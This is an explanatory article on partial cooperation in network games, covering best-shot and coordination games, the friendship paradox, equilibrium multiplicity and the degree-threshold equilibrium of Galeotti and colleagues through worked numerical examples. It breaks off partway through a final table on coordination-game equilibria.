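# Partial cooperation in network games: the model of Galeotti and colleagues and the effect of unequal neighbourhoods

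## Games played with neighbours, and what partial cooperation means

A network game models a group of people in which each person's gain depends on their own choice and the choices of the people they are linked to. Suppose that every household on a lane needs a tall ladder a few times a year, and that anyone who owns one will lend it next door. A household that buys a ladder can use it but has to pay for it. A household that doesn't buy one can borrow a neighbour's for free, or goes without if no neighbour has one. Each household would rather borrow than buy, and would rather buy than go without. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) study this decision in *Why You Should Charge Your Friends for Borrowing Your Stuff*. Their examples include portable cribs, ski gear, hiking equipment, and expensive microscopes that one investigator buys and collaborators use.

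In this example the households are the players. A network is the players together with the links between them. A player's neighbours are the players they are linked to, and a player's degree is the number of neighbours they have. On a lane of four households, where each lends only to the households next door, the two end households have degree 1 and the two middle households have degree 2. Links can also join friends, coauthors or trading firms. Of the other players, only neighbours directly affect a player's payoff, but Jackson and Zenou (2012) point out in *Games on Networks* that influence can still pass along a chain. The first household's choice may change what the second does, which matters to the third.

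### The best-shot game

Economists call the ladder decision a best-shot game. Each player chooses between action 1 (cooperate, here by buying the ladder) and action 0 (do not). A player who cooperates gets a benefit of 1 and pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, so their payoff is 1 − c whatever the neighbours do. A player who does not cooperate gets 1 if at least one neighbour cooperates and 0 otherwise. Payoffs are measured relative to the benefit, so if using a ladder is worth $100 to a household and a ladder costs $40, c is 40/100 = 0.4.

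In a best-shot game, only the highest contribution in a neighbourhood counts, so a second ladder next door adds nothing to the first. This assumes that the ladder is never out on loan when somebody wants it, which Shin and colleagues think is close enough to true for things that people need only occasionally.

Game theorists usually predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing their own action while everyone else keeps to theirs. In the lane of four households with c = 0.4, suppose the first and third buy ladders. Each earns 0.6 and would earn 0 without its ladder, because none of its neighbours owns one. The second and fourth borrow and earn 1, which buying would cut to 0.6. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if only the second and fourth households buy. That one small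 network can have several equilibria is a serious problem for the theory.

### The coordination game

Other choices become more valuable as more neighbours make them. In *Network Games*, Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) describe a student who hopes to become a diplomat and is deciding whether to learn a language. The language is worth more to the student if more of their future contacts speak it. Researchers face a similar decision when they choose software that has to be compatible with their coauthors' software.

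The coordination game represents this with a second payoff rule. A cooperator, meaning a player who adopts the joint behaviour, gains α for each cooperating neighbour and loses c, so with m cooperating neighbours the payoff is α × m − c. A non-cooperator gets 0. Because α is positive but smaller than c, one cooperating neighbour is never enough to make cooperating worthwhile. With α = 0.3 and c = 0.4, a player needs at least two.

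The table shows how much a player gains by cooperating instead of not cooperating in each game, using these numbers.

| Cooperating neighbours | Gain from cooperating, best-shot game | Gain from cooperating, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

In the best-shot game, actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that a player gains less from cooperating when more of their neighbours cooperate. In the coordination game, actions are strategic complements, so the player gains more from cooperating when more neighbours do. Galeotti and colleagues define substitutes as games where this gain never rises with the neighbours' actions, and complements as games where it never falls. A gain that drops once and then stays flat therefore still counts as substitutes. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, instead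 classify games by whether a player's best reply, the action with the highest payoff given what the neighbours do, falls or rises as the neighbours do more. The two definitions agree for these two games. Researchers still divide the field this way, as *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) does in its account of earlier work.

The effect of degree depends on the version of the coordination game. In the version that Jackson and Zenou present, a cooperator gains from each cooperating neighbour and loses from each non-cooperating one, so whether cooperating is worthwhile depends on the share of neighbours who cooperate. Under the rule above, it depends only on the number who cooperate, so an extra neighbour can never make cooperating less attractive, and a well-connected player is more likely to have the two cooperating neighbours they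 need.

Both payoff rules appear as opening examples in *Network Games*, a 2010 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* by the economists Andrea Galeotti, Sanjeev Goyal, Matthew Jackson, Fernando Vega-Redondo and Leeat Yariv. Even the simplest games on networks have many equilibria, with "a bewildering range of possible outcomes". Galeotti and colleagues solved this problem by assuming that players know their own degree but not who their neighbours will be, which makes equilibrium behaviour switch at a threshold degree.

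### Partial cooperation, and two meanings of "mixed"

Galeotti and colleagues speak only of actions 0 and 1, and suggest reading action 1 as acquiring information or getting a vaccination. A later paper that simulates the same two games, *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games* (Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez, 2015), interprets action 1 as cooperating and action 0 as defecting. The label is reasonable because in both games a player never loses when a neighbour chooses action 1. But cooperation here does not mean self-sacrifice, since a household that buys a ladder in equilibrium does so because it would otherwise have no ladder.

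Partial cooperation is an outcome in which some players cooperate and others do not. In the best-shot game, if everyone cooperated, any player with a neighbour could stop and still get the benefit. If nobody cooperated, any player would gain 1 − c by starting. So on any network with at least one link, every equilibrium in which players do not randomize has both cooperators and non-cooperators.

Partial cooperation is only one possible equilibrium of the coordination game. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to cooperate, since a lone cooperator would earn −c. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to cooperate if every player has enough neighbours to cover the cost, which means at least two each when α = 0.3 and c = 0.4. With the same values, suppose three friends all know one another and a fourth person knows only one of them. If the three friends cooperate, each has two cooperating neighbours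 and earns 0.2. The fourth has only one cooperating neighbour and would earn −0.1 by cooperating, so does not. Nobody gains by switching, so partial cooperation is an equilibrium here too.

Writers on these games often call such outcomes "mixed", which can be confusing. Cimini and colleagues use "mixed state" for a population in which some players cooperate and others don't. In game theory generally, a mixed strategy is one in which a single player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. The lane with ladders at the first and third households is a mixed population, but none of its households chooses at random.

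Randomising can also happen without partial cooperation. Suppose two households have only each other for neighbours, again with c = 0.4, and each buys a ladder with probability 0.6. A household that buys earns 0.6 for certain, and one that does not buy earns 1 with probability 0.6, which is also 0.6 on average. Neither can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium as well. Both households buy 36 per cent of the time and neither buys 16 per cent of the time. Exactly one buys in the remaining 48 per cent, and only then is the outcome partial cooperation.

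In a large population, the two senses of partial cooperation are hard to tell apart. Galeotti and colleagues give an example in which players with two neighbours cooperate with probability 3/4. Among thousands of such players, about three quarters will cooperate on any one occasion. An observer would see the same thing if three quarters of them always cooperated and the rest never did.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

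In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. The argument in *Dominant strategy in repeated games on networks* (2024) needs only T > R and P > S, which mean that defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates or defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once.

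Putting the game on a network does not change this. In *Collaboration in Social Networks* (Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin, 2011), a player who contributes raises each neighbour's payoff by 1 and lowers their own by a fixed amount, like a household buying a ladder that only its neighbours may use. If that amount is 0.4, a player with three contributing neighbours gets 3 by defecting and 2.6 by contributing, and a player with thirty gets 30 by defecting and 29.6 by contributing. The loss is 0.4 however many neighbours contribute.

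So everyone defects in equilibrium on any network, whatever their degree. This would still hold if the players could not see the network, because no belief about their neighbours could make contributing the better choice. In the best-shot and coordination games, the best choice depends on what the neighbours do, so degree can affect it.

All this applies to a game that people play once. Dall'Asta and colleagues show that when the same neighbours meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, players can make their contributions conditional on those of others, and some contributors can then coexist with players who always defect. If contributing costs less than 1, the contributors form pairs in which each would punish the other for stopping. If it costs between 1 and 2, they form closed loops. This is also partial cooperation, but it depends on threats about future rounds, which one-shot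 games don't have.

### Who a neighbour is likely to be

In both the best-shot and the coordination game, a player who does not know their neighbours has to guess how likely those neighbours are to cooperate. If behaviour varies with degree, the guess depends on how many links a neighbour probably has. Whenever players differ in degree, a neighbour is not a typical member of the population.

Galeotti and colleagues use an example in which half the players have 2 links and half have 10. Among 100 such players, the 50 with 2 links account for 100 link ends, and the 50 with 10 links account for 500. Following a link at random therefore leads to a player with 10 links five times out of six, even though only half the players have that many.

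The degree distribution, P(d), is the share of players who have each degree d, here one half each for degrees 2 and 10. The neighbour-degree distribution is the chance that a randomly chosen neighbour has each degree, here one sixth for degree 2 and five sixths for degree 10. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (Jackson, 2016) gives the general formula, in which the chance that a neighbour has degree d is d × P(d) divided by the average degree. For d = 10 this is 10 × 0.5 / 6, or five sixths. This form assumes that players' degrees are independent of their neighbours' degrees.

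A neighbour's expected degree therefore equals the average degree plus the variance of degrees divided by that average. In the example this is 6 + 16/6, or about 8.7, so the average neighbour has almost three more links than the average player. The sociologist Scott Feld pointed out this effect in 1991, and it is now called the friendship paradox. Jackson illustrates it with 135 households in an Indian village, where a link means that two households borrow and lend kerosene and rice. Neighbours there had over 40 per cent more links than the average household.

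Unequal neighbourhoods affect how common cooperation appears to the players. Suppose half the players have 2 links and always cooperate, while the other half have 10 links and never do. Half the population cooperates, but only one neighbour in six does. If the two groups swap behaviour, half the population still cooperates, but five neighbours in six do. Jackson argues that people who judge the population by their own neighbours will overestimate how much others free-ride when actions are substitutes, and how many join in when actions are complements.

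Jackson connects the case of complements to surveys of drinking among more than 72,000 American students. The median student reported having 4 drinks on the last social occasion, and over 70 per cent overestimated the typical student's consumption at their own college by at least one drink. Students may have under-reported their own drinking, but Jackson doubts that this explains the whole gap.

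## Theory when players know the whole network: many equilibria

Under what game theorists call complete information, players know the whole network and do not need to guess how well connected their neighbours are. This extra knowledge makes their behaviour harder for an outsider to predict, because they can settle into many different equilibria that depend on exactly who is linked to whom.

### Stars and separate groups

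Galeotti and colleagues begin with a star, a network in which one central player is linked to several outer players who have no other links. If players do not randomise, the best-shot game has exactly two equilibria on this network. If the centre buys a ladder, every outer player can borrow it, so none of them buys. If the centre does not buy, the outer players cannot borrow, so they all buy and the centre borrows from them.

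In a star with five outer players and c = 0.4, there is one equilibrium in which only the centre buys, earning 0.6 while each outer player earns 1. In the other, only the outer players buy, each earning 0.6 while the centre earns 1. The centre has the most links, yet it is the only cooperator in the first equilibrium and the only non-cooperator in the second, so an observer cannot predict from degree alone who will cooperate.

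Now take two such stars, with twelve players in all. Everyone has access to a ladder in any equilibrium, so the total payoff is 12 minus c for each cooperator. If both centres cooperate, the total is 12 − 2c, or 11.2. Linking the two centres lets each borrow from the other, so they can no longer both buy in equilibrium. If one stops buying, it saves 0.4, but its five outer players lose their lender and must each spend 0.4. That equilibrium has six cooperators and a total of 12 − 6c, or 9.6. In the other kind of equilibrium, all ten outer players buy, and the total is 12 − 10c, or 8.

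The size of the loss depends on which equilibrium the players started in and where the link is added. Before the link existed, each star had two equilibria, so the pair had four. Linking the centres removes only the equilibrium in which both centres cooperate, so players in any of the other three could carry on as before. If the link instead joins one centre to an outer player of the other star, both centres can go on cooperating, because that outer player was not cooperating anyway.

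For the coordination game, Galeotti and colleagues use two separate groups, one of three players and one of four, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it. In equilibrium, either group, both, or neither may cooperate. With α = 0.3 and c = 0.4, each member of the smaller group earns 0.2 if that group cooperates, and each member of the larger group earns 0.5 if theirs does. The smaller group can cooperate only if 2α is at least c, so if c were 0.7, only the group of four could cooperate.

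The two games differ in how much the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the coordination game, everyone does at least as well when both groups cooperate as in any other equilibrium. In the star, the centre prefers the equilibrium where the outer players buy, while the outer players prefer the one where the centre buys.

### Cooperators as a maximal independent set

*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) shows that in every best-shot equilibrium on any network, the cooperators form a maximal independent set. "Independent" means that no two cooperators are linked, since otherwise either could stop buying and borrow from the other. "Maximal" means that every non-cooperator is linked to at least one cooperator, since a player without one would gain by buying.

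Consider Ann, Ben and Cat, who all know one another, and Dan, who knows only Cat. If Cat buys, the other three can borrow, so Cat alone is a maximal independent set. If Ann buys, Ben and Cat can borrow but Dan cannot, so Dan buys too. Similarly, if Ben buys, Dan must also buy. Ann and Ben cannot both be cooperators because they are linked. The network therefore has three equilibria, one with a single cooperator and two with a pair.

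Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, gives a procedure that always produces such a set. It goes through the players in any order and adds each one unless they are linked to somebody already in the set. Starting with Cat gives Cat alone, and starting with Ann gives Ann and Dan. The procedure works on every network where links run both ways, so the best-shot game on these networks always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

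In Bramoullé and Kranton's own model, players can contribute any amount. A player benefits from the sum of their own and their neighbours' contributions, with diminishing returns, and pays a constant cost per unit. A player with no neighbours would contribute until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, and this amount is set to 1. In equilibrium, each player contributes just enough to bring the sum up to 1, or nothing if their neighbours already contribute that much. Maximal independent sets are still equilibria, with members contributing 1 and everyone else 0.

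Divisible contributions also allow equilibria in which everyone gives something. For example, three mutual friends can each contribute a third. A star has no such equilibrium, because the centre's contribution would have to add up to 1 with any one outer player's contribution and also with all five together. That is possible only if the outer players give nothing.

### Which equilibria survive a small disturbance

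One way to reduce the number of equilibria is to keep only those that players would return to after a small disturbance. Suppose a free-rider has only one contributing neighbour, who cuts back from 1 to 0.9. The free-rider then adds 0.1, so the contributor has no reason to go back to 1, and the players do not return to the old equilibrium. If the free-rider has two contributing neighbours and both cut back to 0.9, the free-rider still has 1.8 nearby and adds nothing, so both contributors go back to 1.

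Under Bramoullé and Kranton's condition, which follows this reasoning, an equilibrium is stable only if the contributors form a maximal independent set and every non-contributor has at least two of them as neighbours. On the star with five outer players, the equilibrium where all the outer players contribute meets the condition, and the one where only the centre contributes fails it. On the two linked stars, only the equilibrium worth 12 − 10c meets it. In both networks, the condition keeps the equilibrium with the most contributors and the highest total cost.

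On many networks, no equilibrium passes this test, which requires every non-contributor to have at least two contributing neighbours. In the lane of four households, each end household has only one neighbour, so both ends would have to contribute. The second household would then have only one contributing neighbour. Galeotti and colleagues raise this as an objection to the approach and instead limit what players know. They add that in games like the best-shot game, each player typically loses by switching alone, so the usual ways of ruling out weak equilibria don't eliminate any.

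### Reaching the equilibrium with the fewest cooperators

A planner who cares about total cost would prefer the equilibrium with the fewest cooperators. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2018) shows how much the choice of equilibrium matters by listing every equilibrium on two networks of 20 players. In one network, every player has four links. In the other, the average is also four, but a few players have many more. Finding all the equilibria required checking each of the roughly one million combinations of actions.

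| Number of cooperators | Equilibria when all have 4 links | Equilibria when links are unequal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 6 |
| 7 | 42 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 128 | 48 |

With c = 0.4, total payoff on the unequal network ranges from 15.2 with twelve cooperators to 18.4 with four. These are single examples, and other networks generated by the same process had very different counts.

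Dall'Asta and colleagues propose a method for a planner who can see what players do but not how they are linked. Starting from an equilibrium, the planner picks a non-cooperator at random and pays them to cooperate. Their cooperating neighbours now have a reason to stop, which may leave other players without a cooperating neighbour, and those players may start to cooperate. The changes never spread more than two links from the paid player and always end in a new equilibrium.

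If the new equilibrium does not have more cooperators, the planner keeps it. If it has m more, the planner keeps it with probability t^(−εm) and otherwise reverses the payments, where t is the step number and ε is a small positive constant. Accepting some bad moves lets the process escape from equilibria that no single payment can improve. The planner accepts fewer bad moves as t grows.

As time goes to infinity, the process is certain to reach the fewest possible cooperators if ε is less than 1/(nd), where n is the number of equilibria and d is the gap between the largest and smallest number of cooperators. On the network where everyone has four links, this bound is 1/(128 × 4), or about 0.002. With ε at that value, the planner would still accept an extra cooperator 97 per cent of the time after a million steps.

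The process is faster but less reliable with larger values of ε. Dall'Asta and colleagues simulated values from 10 to 1,000 times the bound on 50 networks of each kind. On the equal networks, at least half of the runs found the minimum even at the fastest setting. On the unequal networks, fewer than half did, because the process got stuck in equilibria with many more cooperators than necessary. Paying the best-connected players to cooperate can also miss the best equilibrium. In one of the equilibria with four cooperators in the unequal network above, a player with ten links does not cooperate, while two players with three links do.

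### Divisible effort and the lowest eigenvalue

So far, a neighbour's contribution has been worth as much as one's own. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) let it be worth only a fraction δ as much, where δ, the spillover, is between 0 and 1. A player's best reply is an effort of 1 − δ × (the sum of the neighbours' efforts), or 0 if that is negative. They show that the equilibrium is unique when δ is less than 1/|λ|, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix.

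Suppose every player has a number, and each number is replaced with the sum of the neighbours' numbers. For certain starting patterns, this multiplies every number by the same factor, and these factors are the network's eigenvalues. For example, six players could form two sides of three, with each player linked to everyone on the other side and no one on their own. If one side starts with +1 and the other with −1, the first side gets −3 and the second +3, so the factor is −3. This is the network's lowest eigenvalue, and equilibrium is unique for δ below 1/3.

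The proof uses a single function that all the players act as if they were maximising:

φ = (sum of efforts) − ½ × (sum of squared efforts) − δ × (sum over links of the product of the two efforts at its ends)

When a player changes effort, φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff in one version of the game. All versions with the same best replies have the same equilibria, so studying φ is enough. If 1 + δλ is positive, φ is a dome with a single peak, so there is one equilibrium. If 1 + δλ is negative, φ curves upward in some direction, and there may be several equilibria.

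Players can then end up unequal even when their positions are identical. In the two-sided network at δ = 0.2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute 0.625. At δ = 0.5, everyone contributing 0.4 is still an equilibrium, but a small disturbance would grow. The stable equilibria are the two in which one side contributes 1 and the other side nothing. Bramoullé and colleagues show more generally that when δ is above 1/|λ|, at least one player contributes nothing in every stable equilibrium.

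The number of links per player does not determine which case applies. A triangular prism also has six players with three links each, but its lowest eigenvalue is −2, so equilibrium is unique up to δ = 1/2. When one player in the prism contributes more, that player's neighbours cut back. Two of them are linked, so each one's cut gives the other a reason to cut less. In the two-sided network, a player's neighbours are not linked to each other, so each makes the full adjustment.

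The eigenvalue condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. On the star with five outer players, the condition holds only for δ up to about 0.45, yet the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1. For δ below 0.2, everybody contributes, the centre less than the others. From 0.2 upward, the outer players contribute 1 and the centre nothing. The equilibrium in which only the centre contributes exists only when δ is exactly 1, meaning that a neighbour's contribution perfectly replaces one's own. According to *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025), Allouch has since found conditions for uniqueness when best replies are not linear.

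### How long players take to settle

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if players reach it in a reasonable time. Wojciech Misiak and Marcin Dziubiński study how long this takes in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, using the same linear best replies. At each step, one randomly chosen player switches to their best reply. A round has as many steps as there are players.

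Near a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks each round by a constant factor, which in a large group is about e^−(1 + δλ), where λ is now the lowest eigenvalue of the network among contributors only. The distance halves in about 1.4 rounds if 1 + δλ is 0.5, and in about 69 rounds if it is 0.01. Players therefore settle slowly when the spillover is just below the level at which their equilibrium stops being stable.

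A second cause of delay is harder to spot, because play can seem to have reached an equilibrium and then shift to a different pattern. Suppose five players are in a row with δ = 0.99, and the second and fourth contribute 1 while the others contribute nothing. The middle player's neighbours contribute enough that the middle player stays at 0. The first two players slowly drift towards contributing about 0.5025 each, and so do the last two. When they get close, the middle player receives 0.99 × (0.5025 + 0.5025), or about 0.995, just short of 1. The middle player then starts to contribute, and the row shifts to a pattern in which the first, third and fifth players contribute 1. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle, and it slowed about 21 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs on this network.

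One reshuffle can set off another. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that, for any spillover between about 0.62 and 1, no upper bound on expected settling time holds for all networks. A network's eigenvalues do not determine whether it settles slowly. A star with four outer players has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four players plus one player with no links, but only the ring slows down sharply near δ = 1/2.

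These delays arise because players can adjust their contributions by tiny amounts. In the all-or-nothing best-shot game, Dall'Asta and colleagues show that changes stop within two links, so a single disturbance dies out after a few switches.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Goyal's procedure finds one best-shot equilibrium quickly, even on a large network. Finding the one with the fewest cooperators is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of players. Listing all the equilibria can take exponentially long because there can be exponentially many.

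If links run one way, finding even one equilibrium can be hard. Suppose three people stand in a ring and each can use only the good of the person before them. If the first buys, the second doesn't, so the third must, and then the first should not have bought. If the first doesn't buy, the second must, so the third doesn't, and then the first should have bought. There is therefore no equilibrium without randomising. Earlier work showed that deciding whether a one-way network has such an equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

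*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on how many neighbours can share each good, as when a streaming service caps the number of users on an account. If each buyer can share with only one other person, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is still NP-complete in general, but it is easy when every player can reach every other by following links. If buyers can share with two or more, the problem is NP-complete even on those networks. When links run both ways, an equilibrium always exists, with or without such limits, and a computer can find one quickly. These results make equilibrium a less convincing prediction on large one-way networks, since players may have no practical way to find one even if it exists.

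### When players choose their links

All of these models take the network as given. Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, let players choose their links as well as their contributions. Their example is information, such as which products are worth buying. Each player can collect information personally or pay for links to people who have collected it. Player i's payoff is

f(x_i + the sum of x_j over i's neighbours) − c × x_i − k × (the number of links i pays for)

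Here x_i is the amount of information that player i collects, and f is the value of information, which rises at a diminishing rate. Each unit costs c to collect, and each link costs k. Only one of the two players has to bear the cost of a link, and each can then use the other's information. A player with no links would collect ŷ.

If k is more than cŷ, a link costs more than collecting all the information oneself, so nobody forms one. If k is less than cŷ, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by changing anything) has a small core of players who collect information. The core members are all linked to one another and together collect exactly ŷ. Everyone else collects nothing and pays for a link to each core member.

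The argument for a small core has three steps. Anyone who collects information must end up with exactly ŷ in total, because otherwise they would change how much they collect. If a link to a particular collector is worth forming for one player, it is worth forming for every other player, so everyone connects to every collector and the whole group's information adds up to ŷ. A link to someone who has collected x saves c × x and costs k, so nobody forms it unless x is more than k/c. Since each collector must collect more than k/c and the total is ŷ, there must be fewer than cŷ/k collectors.

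Suppose that ŷ = 1, c = 0.4 and k = 0.1. Each collector must supply more than 0.25, so there can be at most three, whatever the size of the group. That is at most 30 per cent of a group of ten and 0.3 per cent of a group of 1,000, and the share shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If k rises to 0.15, each collector must supply more than 0.375, so there can be at most two. On a fixed network the share need not shrink. In a population made up of separate pairs, half the players buy the ladder in the best-shot game, however many pairs there are.

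The model does not determine which of several identical players will form the core. But Galeotti and Goyal show that if one player can collect information at a slightly lower cost than the rest, that player becomes the only hub in every strict equilibrium, and the others collect little or nothing themselves.

Galeotti and Goyal set out to explain surveys in which a minority of people were the main source of information for the rest. The minority was 20 per cent of 4,000 people in one survey and 25 per cent of 1,400 in another. Those shares are much too large for a single group with at most a handful of people collecting information. The model fits them better if the people surveyed belonged to many smaller groups, each with its own few collectors.

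More links can also lead to more contributors. In *More connection, less community* (Langtry, 2025), people decide how much time to spend in their local community, which affects how many friends they have there, and then how much to contribute to goods that the whole community shares. Contributors earn a reward only if word of their contribution passes from friend to friend until it reaches someone able to reward them. When the network is well connected, everyone whose cost is below the reward contributes. When connectedness falls below a critical level, news no longer travels far and only people who do not find contributing costly still contribute, so provision drops suddenly. This drop does not come from players free-riding on their neighbours.

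## Theory when players know only their own number of neighbours: the threshold equilibrium

A player who knows the whole network can base their action on any detail of it, which is how the centre of a star can be the only buyer in one equilibrium and the only borrower in another. In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, players know how many neighbours they will have when they act, but not who those neighbours will be, so their action can depend only on that number. For example, somebody deciding whether to have a flu vaccination may have a good idea of how many people they will meet over the year without knowing who those people will be.

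### The model

A player with d neighbours who chooses action x gets the payoff v_d(x, x_1, …, x_d), where x_1 to x_d are the neighbours' actions. In the best-shot and coordination games every action is 0 or 1, though the model also allows actions in between. Players with the same number of neighbours have the same payoff function, and a player's payoff stays the same if two neighbours swap actions.

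Each player knows their own degree and has beliefs about their neighbours' degrees. These beliefs come from a common prior. Everybody starts with the same view of how likely each possible network is and updates it on learning their own degree. A player with many links might expect different neighbours from a player with few. In the simplest case, independence, both expect the same, and each neighbour's degree is a separate draw from the neighbour-degree distribution, Q(d). This is approximately true in large networks whose links form at random.

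A strategy σ gives, for each degree d, the probability σ(d) that a player with that degree cooperates. If everyone follows the same strategy, the chance that any one neighbour cooperates is

q = the sum over all degrees d of Q(d) × σ(d)

The strategy is a symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, at every degree, it gives the highest expected payoff to a player who knows only their own degree and expects everyone else to follow the same strategy. Under independence, q is all a player needs to know about the others. One can therefore look for an equilibrium by guessing q, working out what players of each degree would do, and checking that their choices produce the same q.

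To compare players of different degrees, Galeotti and colleagues use a condition that they call Property A. It states that an extra neighbour who chooses 0 is worth the same as no extra neighbour:

v_(d+1)(x, x_1, …, x_d, 0) = v_d(x, x_1, …, x_d)

The best-shot game satisfies Property A, because a household's payoff does not change when somebody without a ladder moves in next door. The coordination game in which a cooperator earns α for each cooperating neighbour also satisfies it. Property A fails if payoffs depend on the share of neighbours who cooperate, because a new neighbour who chooses 0 lowers the share.

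### Best-shot game: players with few neighbours cooperate

A household that buys a ladder gets 1 − c for certain. A household with d neighbours that does not buy goes without only if none of the d neighbours buys, which happens with probability (1 − q)^d. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^d, and the gain from buying is

(1 − q)^d − c

In equilibrium, q must lie strictly between 0 and 1, for the same reasons that rule out everybody or nobody cooperating when players know the network. This means that (1 − q)^d shrinks as d grows, so the gain from cooperating falls with every extra neighbour. Players below some degree therefore cooperate, and those above it do not.

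In the population where half the players have 2 links and half have 10, a neighbour has 2 links with probability 1/6. Suppose c is 0.4 and only the players with 2 links cooperate, so the probability q that a neighbour cooperates is also 1/6. A player with 2 links then has a (5/6)^2 = 0.69 chance that neither neighbour cooperates. This is more than 0.4, so cooperating is better. For a player with 10 links, the chance that no neighbour cooperates is (5/6)^10 = 0.16, so not cooperating is better, and the pattern is an equilibrium. The opposite pattern, where only the players with 10 links cooperate, is not an equilibrium, because q would be 5/6 and each of them could stop and almost certainly still have a cooperating neighbour.

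Galeotti and colleagues introduce the result with a network in which any two players are linked with the same probability, independently of all other links. If such a network is very large and players have 4 links on average, degrees follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4. A neighbour has the link to the player plus a Poisson number of others. With c = 0.4, players with up to 3 links cooperate in equilibrium. They make up 43 per cent of the population, but only 24 per cent of neighbours have so few links, so q is 0.24.

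| Degree | Share of players | Chance that no neighbour cooperates | Equilibrium action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.00 | cooperate | 0.60 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 0.76 | cooperate | 0.60 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 0.58 | cooperate | 0.60 |
| 3 | 19.5% | 0.44 | cooperate | 0.60 |
| 4 | 19.5% | 0.34 | do not cooperate | 0.66 |
| 5 | 15.6% | 0.26 | do not cooperate | 0.74 |

The remaining 21 per cent or so have 6 or more links and do not cooperate either, so 57 per cent of the population free-ride. Players with 3 links still cooperate because free-riding is worthwhile only for people with enough neighbours to make a cooperator among them likely.

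### When players at the threshold have to randomise

Sometimes there is no equilibrium in which all players up to a certain number of links cooperate and all players with more links don't. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with c = 25/64 (about 0.39), in which each neighbour is equally likely to have 2 or 3 links. If all players with 2 links cooperated and those with 3 didn't, q would be 1/2. A player with 2 links would then have only a 1/4 chance that neither neighbour cooperates, which is less than c, so they would want to stop. If nobody cooperated, q would be 0 and everybody would want to start.

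The equilibrium lies in between, where players with 2 links are exactly indifferent. Suppose they cooperate with probability s and players with 3 links never do, so that q = s/2. Indifference requires

(1 − s/2)^2 = 25/64

The square root of 25/64 is 5/8, so s/2 = 3/8 and s = 3/4. Players with 2 links cooperate three quarters of the time. A player with 3 links has a (5/8)^3 = 0.24 chance of having no neighbour who cooperates, which is below 0.39, so they never cooperate.

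In the example, half of all neighbours have 2 links and half have 3, which requires a population where 60 per cent of players have 2 links and 40 per cent have 3. Overall cooperation is therefore 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent, although a player expects only 37.5 per cent of their neighbours to cooperate.

Cimini and colleagues restate the threshold result for players who do not randomise, so players at the threshold degree choose either 0 or 1. Under that restriction, this example has no symmetric equilibrium.

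A reader who compares the formulas in *Network Games* will find two ways of numbering the threshold. The opening discussion defines t as the smallest whole number for which

1 − [1 − (Q(1) + … + Q(t))]^t ≥ 1 − c

This finds the lowest degree at which players would be willing not to cooperate if everyone with that degree or less cooperated. In the Poisson example it gives t = 4, and players with exactly 4 links do not cooperate. Under Proposition 4, the paper's formal statement, players at the threshold must cooperate with positive probability, so the threshold is the highest degree at which anyone cooperates, which is 3 in the Poisson example. Both definitions give the same equilibrium. The thresholds are equal when players at the threshold randomise, as in the example with c = 25/64, where both are 2. Apart from exact ties, they differ by one when no players randomise.

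The threshold is less sharp when players have different costs. In Jackson and Zenou's version, each player's cost is drawn from a continuous distribution, so almost nobody is exactly indifferent and nobody needs to randomise. A player cooperates if their own cost is below (1 − q)^d. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the population with 2 and 10 links, the equilibrium value of q is about 0.198, and 64 per cent of the players with 2 links cooperate, against 11 per cent of those with 10. A researcher studying real choices should therefore expect cooperation to decline with degree rather than stop abruptly at some number of links.

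### Coordination game: players with many neighbours cooperate

In the coordination game, a player with d neighbours expects d × q of them to cooperate, so cooperating is worth α × d × q − c on average, which rises with d. If learning a language is worthwhile for a player with 3 neighbours, it is worth even more to a player with 4. Players therefore cooperate when they have enough neighbours, whereas in the best-shot game they cooperate when they have few.

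Let α = 0.3 and c = 0.5, and let each neighbour be equally likely to have 2 or 4 links. Two thirds of players then have 2 links and one third have 4. Cooperating is worthwhile if a player's expected number of cooperating neighbours, d × q, is at least 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. There are three symmetric equilibria in which players do not randomise.

| Who cooperates | Share of population | Chance that a neighbour cooperates | Payoff with 2 links | Payoff with 4 links |
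|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Players with 4 links | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

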